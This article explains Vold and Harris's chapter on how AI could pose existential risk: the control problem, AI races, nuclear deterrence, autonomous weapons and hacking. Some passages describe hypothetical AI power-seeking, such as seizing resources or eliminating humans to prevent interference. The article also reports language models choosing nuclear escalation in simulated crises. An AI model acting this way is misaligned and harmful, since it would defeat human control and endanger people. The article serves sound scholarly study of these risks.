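# Karina Vold and Daniel Harris on how AI could raise existential risk through war and instability

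## What did Vold and Harris argue?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on broader definitions, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers who saw artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of such risk worried at first about a future system too capable for people to control. Some more recent work considers how AI could lead to a catastrophic war by giving states new reasons to fight or making a nuclear power doubt that its weapons would survive an attack. The philosophers Karina Vold and Daniel R. Harris cover both worries in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*.

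Vold is an associate professor at the University of Toronto who works on the philosophy of cognitive science and AI. Harris is a postdoctoral researcher there whose topics, according to the university, include AI safety, catastrophic risks and game theory. Vold says on the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Karina Vold*, that the two wrote the chapter in 2019 to convince philosophers and other academics, who in Vold's view still needed some convincing, and to give lecturers a text for teaching the subject. They must have kept revising it, since the manuscript cites several works from 2020. The chapter appeared online in 2021, and Oxford University Press published the print edition in 2024.

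Vold and Harris lay out, step by step, other people's arguments about how dangerous AI is, and point out where those arguments are weak or contested. They don't defend a thesis of their own on the question.

### What makes a risk existential

Scholars agree that a threat of extinction is an existential risk, but they disagree about what else counts as one. Vold and Harris list definitions that also include the collapse of global civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale. They separate existential risks from lesser ones using two measures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, scope (how many people a disaster affects) and severity (how badly it affects them). An existential catastrophe is extreme on both measures because it affects all or nearly all future generations and either kills people or permanently ruins their lives.

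A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across much of the world, though the harm need not be permanent or threaten human survival. Bostrom's examples include a thinning ozone layer and a large pandemic. The distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk matters for arguments about war because the world's nuclear arsenals could plainly cause a global catastrophe, yet the experts whom Vold and Harris cite give a relatively low probability to extinction from nuclear war. A later review, *Extinction of the human species*, similarly concludes that nuclear war would be terrible enough to justify great efforts to prevent it, but that its plausibility as a cause of extinction is unclear. Vold and Harris focus mostly on extinction because it is the least controversial kind of existential risk, and this choice makes the arguments that follow harder to establish.

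### The three arguments

Vold and Harris examine three reasons to think that AI threatens humanity's survival. The first is the control problem, the possibility that people cannot control an AI system with a decisive advantage over them. The second is an AI race, in which states or companies compete to gain an advantage from more advanced AI. The third is the weaponization of AI, a term they use for threats ranging from malicious users to autonomous weapons.

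Vold and Harris spend about thirteen pages of the manuscript on the control problem and about seven on the other two topics combined. They say they give the control problem more space because it did not exist before people built intelligent systems, whereas races and weapons raise dangers already familiar from nuclear arms. They still call all three arguments equally important.

Their version of the control argument has four premises. First, it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, perhaps through an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains). Second, people may be unable to control such a system, just as gorillas have little control over their own future, which now depends on humans. Third, a system's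 intelligence is logically independent of its goals (the orthogonality thesis), so a highly intelligent system could have goals that clash with human values. Fourth, almost any intelligent system will tend towards certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, because they help with nearly any final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). It follows that people could build an AI that threatens their existence, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the resources on which human life depends. Vold and Harris find nothing that rules the scenario out, but they judge it a "(very) low probability risk". They say it depends on what would motivate an advanced AI and how far it could change the physical world.

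The verdict conflicts with the argument less than it may seem to, because the argument's conclusion is only about what is possible. Orthogonality shows that a capable system *could* have dangerous goals, but not how often one would. The case that harm is likely depends on instrumental convergence, which critics have challenged. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support fears of power-seeking AI. Vold also lists the strength of the thesis, and the evidence for it, among her research interests. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey a close relative of the control argument and advise readers to treat it as an attempt to show plausibility, not proof or very high probability. Vold and Harris make a claim of about that strength.

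### Two meanings of "indirect"

Vold and Harris call almost every AI risk they discuss "indirect", and on a close reading they use the word in two ways.

They take their definition from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. A catastrophe can end the species directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by removing what people need to survive over the longer term. A direct risk has to reach every person. A gamma ray burst that hit the whole planet would do so, and so might a disease that people carried everywhere before anyone noticed it. Indirect extinction is slower. An asteroid might throw up dust that stops crops from growing for many years, or a war might destroy civilisation, and the survivors might never rebuild it and then die in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Such a catastrophe is *indirect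 in its effects*, meaning that "indirect" describes how the last people die.

Elsewhere Vold and Harris use "indirect" to describe how a catastrophe is caused. They call the risk from people who misuse AI indirect because AI is "just one link in the causal chain", and perhaps a distant one. One of their examples is an AI system that someone instructs to invent a deadly airborne virus. By the definition they borrowed, a virus that killed everyone would be a *direct* risk, so in this passage they must mean that the risk is *indirect in its cause*. Vold and Harris do not draw this distinction themselves. It is an interpretation of their text, though the virus example is hard to read any other way.

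A catastrophe can be indirect in its effects even when AI causes it directly. For example, an AI system might seize farmland, energy and minerals for some goal of its own, leaving people to starve. The system would be the direct cause, but it would kill by taking away what people need to live. In a second case, both the effects and AI's role are indirect. A state might come to believe that a rival's AI can find its hidden nuclear submarines, fear for its deterrent and, in a crisis, fire first. The war would ruin the climate and the harvests, and the survivors would dwindle over the following years. AI would have contributed to the state's fear, but human leaders would have caused the destruction with ordinary nuclear weapons.

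The difference matters for prevention. In the starvation case, preventing the catastrophe means controlling the AI. In the nuclear case, people could intervene at several points, for instance by calming the crisis or by storing food, and each additional step that has to occur makes the whole sequence less likely. The difference also affects how far the catastrophe can be attributed to AI. Vold and Harris say they want to know how far AI can play a "*sine qua non* role", meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without it. An AI that strips the planet obviously plays that role, but AI in the nuclear case does so only if the war would not have broken out anyway, which is much harder to establish.

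Vold and Harris also hold that direct existential risks from AI are even less probable than indirect ones, but their support for this ranking is weak. They quote an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI, told to reverse the acidification of the oceans, uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and suffocates everyone. They class this as an indirect risk, although it looks rather like the poisoned atmosphere that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give as an example of direct risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also class as direct a scenario in which an AI deliberately wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its objectives. Vold and Harris doubt this scenario because it seems to them to assume something like consciousness, which they think is far off. Yet in defending the control argument, they say themselves that a system could harm people for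 purely instrumental reasons without being conscious, and preventing interference is an instrumental reason. This weakness does not affect their treatment of conflict, which does not depend on an AI system's objectives.

### How a race could erode safety

Vold and Harris argue that an AI race could contribute to military conflict between the competitors, and that AI could also destabilize nuclear deterrence. They first argue that a team that fears falling behind has a reason to put less effort into making its systems safe. They take this mechanism from Bostrom, who describes two things that the leader of a close race cannot do without risking its lead.

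The leading team in an AI race would lose its place by pausing for safety work if a rival skipped that work and the delay was longer than the team's lead. The team might have to pause if nobody could build or install the necessary control mechanism until the AI system was already highly developed. If the work took six months, for example, a rival that was three months behind and skipped it would take the lead. Every team can make the same calculation, and without an agreement on safety standards, each may take greater risks to keep up with the others. Bostrom calls this pattern a "risk-race to the bottom".

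Some safety measures might also make an AI considerably slower, or require its developers to limit what it can do. In a tight race, a team that accepts this handicap loses to one that does not. A large enough lead eases the problem, because the frontrunner can run a slower system and still be ahead. The danger therefore comes from a close race for a very large prize, and competition alone need not produce it. Vold and Harris add that a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman supports the claim that races give developers an incentive to sacrifice safety.

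Neglecting safety can cause many kinds of harm. For example, developers may give a system a badly stated objective or leave flaws that attackers exploit. Vold and Harris think such neglect could threaten human survival, but "certainly not directly", and they describe only one indirect route. Developers in a hurry may leave out precautions that would prevent an intelligence explosion, such as designing a system so that it has no motive to improve itself. The race would then make a catastrophic loss of control more likely.

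This path leads back to the control problem. AI competition is an indirect cause, but the last stage still requires a very advanced system, or at least one that far exceeds human ability in some critical domain (Vold and Harris mention stock markets and military decision-making). At least one of the chapter's indirect risks therefore depends on speculation about future AI. The importance of this path also depends on their assessment of the control problem, since a race that doubled a very small probability would leave it very small. Anyone who thinks a loss of control is more likely than they do should find corner-cutting correspondingly more alarming. *Against Racing to AGI*, a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, is more pessimistic, arguing that racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe and undermine the prospects of technical safety research.

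### Judgements without numbers

Vold and Harris assign no probabilities to these arguments. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so the case for expecting one has to be theoretical. Without past cases to check against, guesses about how or when one might happen are subjective, and the usual methods of risk analysis have little data to use. Vold and Harris aim only to separate extreme scenarios that are plausible enough to deserve study from those that belong to science fiction.

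Other researchers do give numerical estimates of such risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a 2015 report with estimates between 0.00003% and 5% for different scenarios that could end in the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. These estimates concern different events, so some variation is expected, but none of them is based on a record of similar catastrophes either. Vold and Harris still judge likelihood when they refer to a "very low probability" and claim that direct risks are less probable than indirect ones. They offer no method for either judgement, so their account of how each path would work is more valuable than their ranking of the paths.

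One of Vold and Harris's factual assumptions is now out of date. They describe the AI of their time as limited to particular domains, citing game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, and add that many scholars thought general AI a long way off. Only a few years later, Bales and colleagues could already cite language models that score highly on standardised tests, write computer code and hold convincing conversations. Vold has since updated her own account. In an undated interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she speaks of AI that outperforms people in developing scientific theories and proving mathematical theorems. The change does not affect the logic of the control argument, but it removes one reason for thinking the danger remote, which makes "very low probability" less reassuring. It matters less for the arguments about war and deterrence, which never required general AI.

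### Vold's later statements

Vold has continued to work on these questions. In her account for the Future of Life Institute, she describes concerns about catastrophic and existential risks from both narrow and general AI systems as they become more autonomous and enter critical sectors, including finance and security. She is also on the core team of the Artificial Consciousness Initiative, a Toronto research project whose agenda includes the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Weinberg, 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*).

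When Schmidt Sciences asked Vold for the most pressing question about AI that people are likely to solve soon, she chose governance and regulation. She said there were few or no rules about what kinds of AI system people may build, who may build them or how they may use them, and she hoped governments would act. Such rules are relevant to the race argument, because a safety standard that binds every competitor keeps careful developers from falling behind.

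According to *In the mind of the machine*, a University of Toronto profile from April 2025, Vold takes warnings about AI running amok seriously but generally considers herself a "techno optimist", partly because of the computer scientists and engineers in her philosophy classes.

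## How could AI make nuclear war more likely?

Vold and Harris describe two ways AI could help start a war between nuclear powers. Talk of an AI race could turn competitors into enemies, and AI-aided surveillance could make a state doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In both cases people decide to fight, and their weapons don't need to contain AI.

### Race talk as a motive for war

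Vold and Harris take from a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh the argument that describing AI development in militarized language, as a race for technological advantage, encourages each side to see the other as a threat or even an enemy. A government that then believes its rival is heading for technological dominance has a motive to use force, even if nobody has built the dominant AI.

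Such a war would be preventive, with the attacker fearing what its rival could do in a few years rather than what it is about to do now. *Against Racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing and describes it as most plausible when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. That promise would be hard to believe because nobody could enforce it once the rival became the world's strongest power.

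Race language has entered official policy since Vold and Harris wrote. In 2024 a US commission on relations with China advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and in 2025 the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, quotes the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future". China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI.

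According to the commentary, an AI race might frighten governments more than earlier arms races did because policymakers seem to think of AI as winner-takes-all. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, so a state can be far behind in warheads and still be safe. But a leader who believes that second place in AI means permanent defeat may see every advance by a rival as an emergency.

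Some strategists already propose using force against a rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that each power deter the others from racing ahead by standing ready to sabotage their projects, for example by corrupting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or disrupting a data centre's cooling. But the proposal depends on every state understanding the rules well enough not to mistake sabotage for the start of a larger attack, and a government that had spent years calling its rival an enemy might well make that mistake.

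This evidence shows that governments talk about AI as a race, but it is still an inference that the talk brings them closer to war. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) review the research and find that arms races do not reliably cause wars. Arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, such as the one between the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues also cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who doubts that "arms race" is the right term, partly because military spending on AI has not grown at the abnormal rates typical of one.

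### How exposed weapons could lead to a first strike

The argument about surveillance starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, striking first is suicidal, so neither has a strong incentive to provoke or attack the other. This situation is called strategic stability.

States protect their ability to retaliate mostly by hiding or moving their nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, keeps some of its missiles on submarines, while Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. An attacker that cannot locate all of these weapons cannot prevent retaliation. Vold and Harris cite work by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe suggesting that AI could help a state find them through better surveillance, underwater drones and data analysis. A state that could track and destroy all of an opponent's weapons,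 including those on submarines, might think a first strike would work.

Vold and Harris's argument also applies to the state whose weapons are exposed, which may strike first even if it doesn't want war. If it suspects that its rival can now find its submarines, it may reason in a crisis that it could lose its deterrent within minutes unless it uses it now. The rival can work this out too, so it also has a reason to move early, even if it only wants to survive.

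Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim that such a state would feel pressure to "pre-emptively escalate", which covers more than a nuclear strike. The state might send submarines to sea or put missiles on alert, and these steps carry their own risks. Kempkey and colleagues recount how the US Air Force once rushed Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, with only one launch centre working and no coded locks. A single crew could then have physically launched them without authority.

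Fear of a surveillance system could be destabilizing even if the system doesn't work or exist, because deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other. Vold and Harris quote the security scholar Jean-Marc Rickli's warning that "simple misperception of the adversary's AI capabilities is destabilizing in itself". Similar mistakes have happened before. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts how Soviet commanders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in 1983 in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer. AI is probably harder to judge than bombers, because outsiders can estimate the size of a rival's data centres but cannot easily tell what its models would do in battle.

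### What AI adds to the search, and how states can hide

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they doubted that AI would expose submarines soon. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

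AI would most plausibly help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A system might analyze sonar recordings, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and satellite images of faint wakes together, then send underwater drones to follow up. Winter-Levy doubts that this would make submarines easy to find throughout the oceans. It would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay out for long, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The other side can also jam signals or play submarine recordings through an underwater speaker as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

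An attacker also has to find all of the defender's nuclear forces at once. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of destroying all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10). Even at 99% per submarine, at least one would survive about one time in ten, and Winter-Levy says a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. The independence assumption favors the defender, though, because a sensor that can find one submarine will probably find others of the same design.

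Missile trucks may be easier targets. They keep moving and hide in tunnels and under bridges, but AI Frontiers' more pessimistic *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that they are easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are. The locations of missile silos are already known, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. An attacker with good missile defences might not need to destroy every weapon, because it could shoot down the few missiles launched in reply. AI could also help it disable the communications that leaders use to order retaliation.

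Decoys and quieter submarines help only if the defender has time to introduce them. Submarine fleets can be temporarily vulnerable. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly accelerates weapons research, a navy that builds this slowly may not adapt fast enough.

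Better warning could help to calm a crisis, and warning systems have had room to improve. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American systems between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. A study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists improved confidence in warning systems and a more resilient deterrent among AI's possible benefits, but it also lists new ways to attack nuclear forces and the people who guard them. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, instead expects AI to make false alarms more likely, but offers little technical evidence.

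On balance, the technical evidence makes a successful disarming strike look unlikely for now, but this deters a potential attacker more than it reassures a frightened defender. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, and Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system's output showing the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A defender might act because it seriously doubts that its own weapons would survive a strike. Vold and Harris's argument can therefore hold even though submarines are still very hard to locate. However, a state that acts on such a doubt without being able to disarm its rival must still expect retaliation.

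### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Another worry is that governments might let AI systems make the decisions themselves. The best-known recent evidence is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

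On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Once a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would escalate its action by one to three steps.

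Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes with smaller weapons, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

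The 95% figure is the share of games in which at least one side crossed the threshold at least once, not the share of decisions. Payne's category also includes every option above a limited nuclear strike, even two that only threaten or prepare a strategic attack, so the figure may somewhat overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

The rules and instructions also pushed the models towards escalation. Aggression won territory, and in one scenario Payne warned the player that it would lose its allies if it backed down. In another, he told both players that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". The second scenario resembles the crisis that Vold and Harris fear, but Payne wrote the fear into the instructions, so the result cannot show whether AI would create that fear. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for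 firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

Payne also writes that "No one proposes that LLMs [large language models] should make nuclear decisions". The study is a reason for caution about delegating decisions to a model or relying on its advice in a crisis. It provides no evidence on whether AI will expose submarines or how human leaders would react if they thought it had.

### The critics' case

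According to a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, research on AI and nuclear war has focused on the wrong danger, because no government will let AI decide whether to launch. An opponent could try to fool the system with false data, and there has never been a nuclear war to train it on. US law calls for a human in the loop, and political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none on nuclear decisions.

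This is a strong objection to treating Payne's games as a forecast, but it does little to weaken Vold and Harris's two arguments, which depend on human decisions at every step. The commentary similarly predicts that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing and misjudgement, and it adds time pressure as a further concern. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to avoid sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten minutes.

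The commentary is less convincing when it rules out delegation permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for automating nuclear retaliation, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Even a leader who trusts only their own judgement may want a machine to retaliate if an attack kills them or cuts their communications. Exposed weapons could therefore make delegation more tempting, which would connect the two dangers that the commentary treats separately.

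### Whether smaller wars matter too

Vold and Harris consider conflict between the competitors in an AI race. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers could also lead to a great-power war. In the most direct case, two great powers back opposite sides in a local war and are then unable to keep their own forces out of it. Kempkey and colleagues break the risk into four factors:

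$$\text{rate of smaller wars} \times \text{great-power involvement} \times \text{escalation} \times (1 - \text{de-escalation})$$

The last factor is the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. If they succeed 99% of the time and AI reduces that to 98%, the overall risk doubles. These percentages are illustrative, since Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the factors numerically. AI might make failure more likely by spreading many convincing fakes during a crisis or by leaving less time for diplomacy, though it could also improve early warning and communication.

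Smaller wars could also raise the danger indirectly. They can damage trust between great powers and upset alliances, and they give armies a place to test AI-enabled weapons, which may prompt rivals to build their own. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

The best evidence against the direct route is the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy wars and no war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the superpowers successfully managed a high risk, and that AI could weaken the methods that worked. Their examples of close calls make this plausible, but the same record also fits a lower risk than they suppose. They are more confident that smaller wars raise the risk than that the increase is large. Their paper also adds an earlier step to Vold and Harris's causal chain,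 and each added step is one more that might not happen.

### Limits on AI control of nuclear weapons

In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to the commentary from AI Frontiers, this was easy to agree because neither leader would have considered giving up the decision. Congress included the American call for a human in the loop in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can authorize a launch. Other nuclear powers may be less committed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that all of them would respect such a limit.

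Even if they all did, the limit would cover only delegating decisions to AI. The United States and China could leave every decision to humans and still search for each other's submarines, and either could come to fear that the other had found its submarines.

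## How could autonomous weapons, cyber operations and weaker institutions add to the risk?

The arguments about races and deterrence describe wars that could start without anyone wanting them. Vold and Harris also consider the weaponization of AI, where the harm is mostly intended. They call this a misuse risk, meaning a risk from people using AI to do harm. Most misuse would fall far short of threatening humanity. Hacking a company or attacking a crowd with drones is terrible, but it would become an existential catastrophe only if it led to something much larger.

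### Autonomous weapons and the cost of war

Autonomous weapons can locate, select and attack targets without human intervention. The ethical debate about them mostly concerns human dignity, the protection of civilians and who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Vold and Harris conclude that such weapons could threaten human survival only indirectly. They consider two scenarios.

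In one scenario that Vold and Harris discuss, autonomous weapons make governments more willing to go to war. A government that can send machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it may fight over a dispute that it would otherwise have tolerated. Such a war would lead to an existential catastrophe only through a long causal chain, which Vold and Harris say would have to include political disruption, perhaps failing states, and mass murder. They don't rule out any of these steps, but they don't explain how one would lead to the next. They also describe a shorter route, similar to their argument about submarines, in which a state might escalate a crisis merely because it believes that its adversary has autonomous weapons.

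The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on the first step. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Machines can evidently replace some troops, which makes it easier for an outnumbered army to keep fighting. This doesn't show that they make governments more willing to start wars, and Russia invaded in 2022, when both sides had far fewer drones than they do now. Casualties also remain high. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in June 2026 that about 167,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or badly wounded since January, according to Shpodareva (2026), in *Дрони стали головною зброєю* ("Drones have become the main weapon"). A government would save lives by sending machines only if its enemy had few machines of its own.

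The other scenario comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who imagined armed drones that somehow learn to operate independently of their controllers and then destroy humanity. Vold and Harris question how the drones would become independent. If a hacker took them over, this would be ordinary malicious use, and if they malfunctioned by rapidly improving themselves and acquiring hostile goals, it would be an instance of the control problem. Vold and Harris find it hard to see how the scenario is distinct from these two risks.

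This is a fair way to classify the causes, but it passes quickly over more ordinary malfunctions that need no self-improvement. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe automated border patrol systems that start firing on each other by accident. Neither system would need any goal beyond guarding its border. The exchange itself might kill few people, but governments or other automated systems could respond as if it were the start of a war. Vold and Harris do accept, in general, that more automated control over weapons means more harm when something goes wrong.

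### Could autonomous weapons kill a million people?

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) conclude that autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small armed drones, are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe on their own in the near term. Their paper, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, is the most detailed assessment of this possibility. It sets the threshold for such a catastrophe at one million or more deaths, across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive, so a weapon that falls short of this threshold is very far from causing extinction directly.

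One of their reasons is that states already have other ways to kill on this scale, and drones may not be a better bargain. They discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposes that a small anti-personnel drone costs $100, that half of the drones succeed, and that delivering them doubles the cost. The price of an attack with 100,000 casualties would then be

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.5} \times \$100 \times 2 = \$40 \text{ million}.$$

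For comparison, a Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues judge that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. Swarms might still attract a state that cannot obtain fissile material. Under Aguirre's assumptions, even a swarm attack causing a million casualties would cost only $400 million. Many governments could afford that, so cost alone is a weak obstacle.

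Maas and colleagues put more weight on supply. In 2019, the defence information group Janes estimated that militaries around the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Maas and colleagues thought it would be hard to procure enough autonomous weapons for a global catastrophe within about ten years. They allowed, however, that a motivated state could expand production quickly, and that the much larger civilian drone industry could make attacks on that scale feasible if it switched to weapons.

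Production has since grown far beyond that estimate. In July 2026 Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). By his figure, Ukraine alone makes more than a hundred times as many drones in a year as Janes expected the world's militaries to buy in ten. His figure covers drones of every kind, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the argument from supply still fails.

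The same war suggests that large numbers of drones alone don't produce killing on the scale Aguirre imagines. If Ukraine made drones at the rate Zelensky gave throughout the first half of 2026, it built about five million in the period for which Fedorov counted 167,000 Russians killed or badly wounded. That is roughly 30 drones for each serious casualty, compared with Aguirre's two. The comparison is crude because both figures are one government's claims, other weapons caused some of the casualties, and many drones scout, carry supplies or sit in storage. Soldiers also dig in and jam signals, which people in an undefended city could not do. Still, the comparison suggests that a real campaign can cause far fewer casualties than a calculation based on unit prices would predict.

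Most of these drones are also not fully autonomous. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes Fedorov as saying that drones make over 95% of battlefield strikes, but this figure includes drones that people steer. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that both armies use AI to navigate, recognize targets and guide drones towards them. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though McAuliffe thinks that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating together within a few years. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists similarly say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely.

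A drone that needs a pilot ties up a trained person, so autonomy would remove one of the main limits on how many drones an army can use at once. But defences are changing too. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe how Russia escalated its air attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptor drones. Maas and colleagues cite the researcher Alexey Turchin, who thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk only under several conditions, including that defences lag behind and that militaries embrace swarms as a strategic offensive weapon. Neither of these two conditions clearly holds in Ukraine.

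Their conclusion therefore still looks right for the near term, but it now depends less on production and more on defences, the difficulty of delivering millions of drones to their targets, and the deadlier weapons that states already own. They also allow for exceptions. Drones might spread chemical or biological agents, with a death toll that would depend mainly on the agent. Drones might also attack nuclear power plants or a future programme to cool the climate, and suddenly interrupting that programme could send temperatures back up. A government might also use drones for mass repression or genocide. This last case deserves more attention than it gets, because civilians would have few jammers or interceptors and the government would not have to find thousands of soldiers willing to shoot.

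Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe, but they think the spread of these weapons would make such a catastrophe more likely. Like Vold and Harris, they see the risk as indirect, and on their account it depends mostly on how governments respond to the weapons.

### Hackers, infrastructure and nuclear systems

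Vold and Harris's examples of malicious use include attacks on critical infrastructure and automated hacking, in which software finds and exploits flaws in other software. They imagine a lone actor using AI to break into the systems that run large projects, such as satellites. They also expect malicious actors to target automated systems that can fight or have any link to nuclear missiles. In their most extreme example, someone instructs an AI system to launch a country's entire nuclear arsenal.

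This last case is the easiest to link to existential catastrophe, but people still have to authorize a nuclear launch, and Vold and Harris don't explain how a hacker would get past them. An intruder might more plausibly deceive the people in charge or cut them off. Clarke and Whittlestone mention conflict-prediction systems that wrongly warn of an imminent attack, and cyberattacks that disable an opponent's nuclear command and control. In either case, the intruder would exploit existing fears about deterrence, and leaders themselves would decide to launch.

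States are more likely than a lone hacker to be behind such an intrusion, because they break into each other's networks all the time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, refer to the "cybersecurity dilemma", in which states feel pressure to penetrate one another's networks pre-emptively and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Access takes time to prepare, so a state that waits until a crisis begins may be unable to get into its rival's systems when it needs to learn the rival's plans or stop an attack. States therefore break in early, even if they only want to defend themselves.

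A state that discovers an intruder in its network often cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack, because the same access can serve both purposes. This uncertainty is alarming in a power grid, and in a nuclear command system it may lead the state to fear that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report a common worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would make such fears worse. Vold and Harris classify hacking as misuse, but this danger fits poorly there because it can arise without anyone being malicious.

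Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, also see cyber operations chiefly as a source of tension between states rather than a separate route to catastrophe. They suggest that a nuclear first strike could become more likely if a state got better at uncovering its adversary's secrets or at protecting its own. Better protection could have this effect because a rival that can no longer see what the state is doing may assume the worst.

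### Whether AI favours attack or defence

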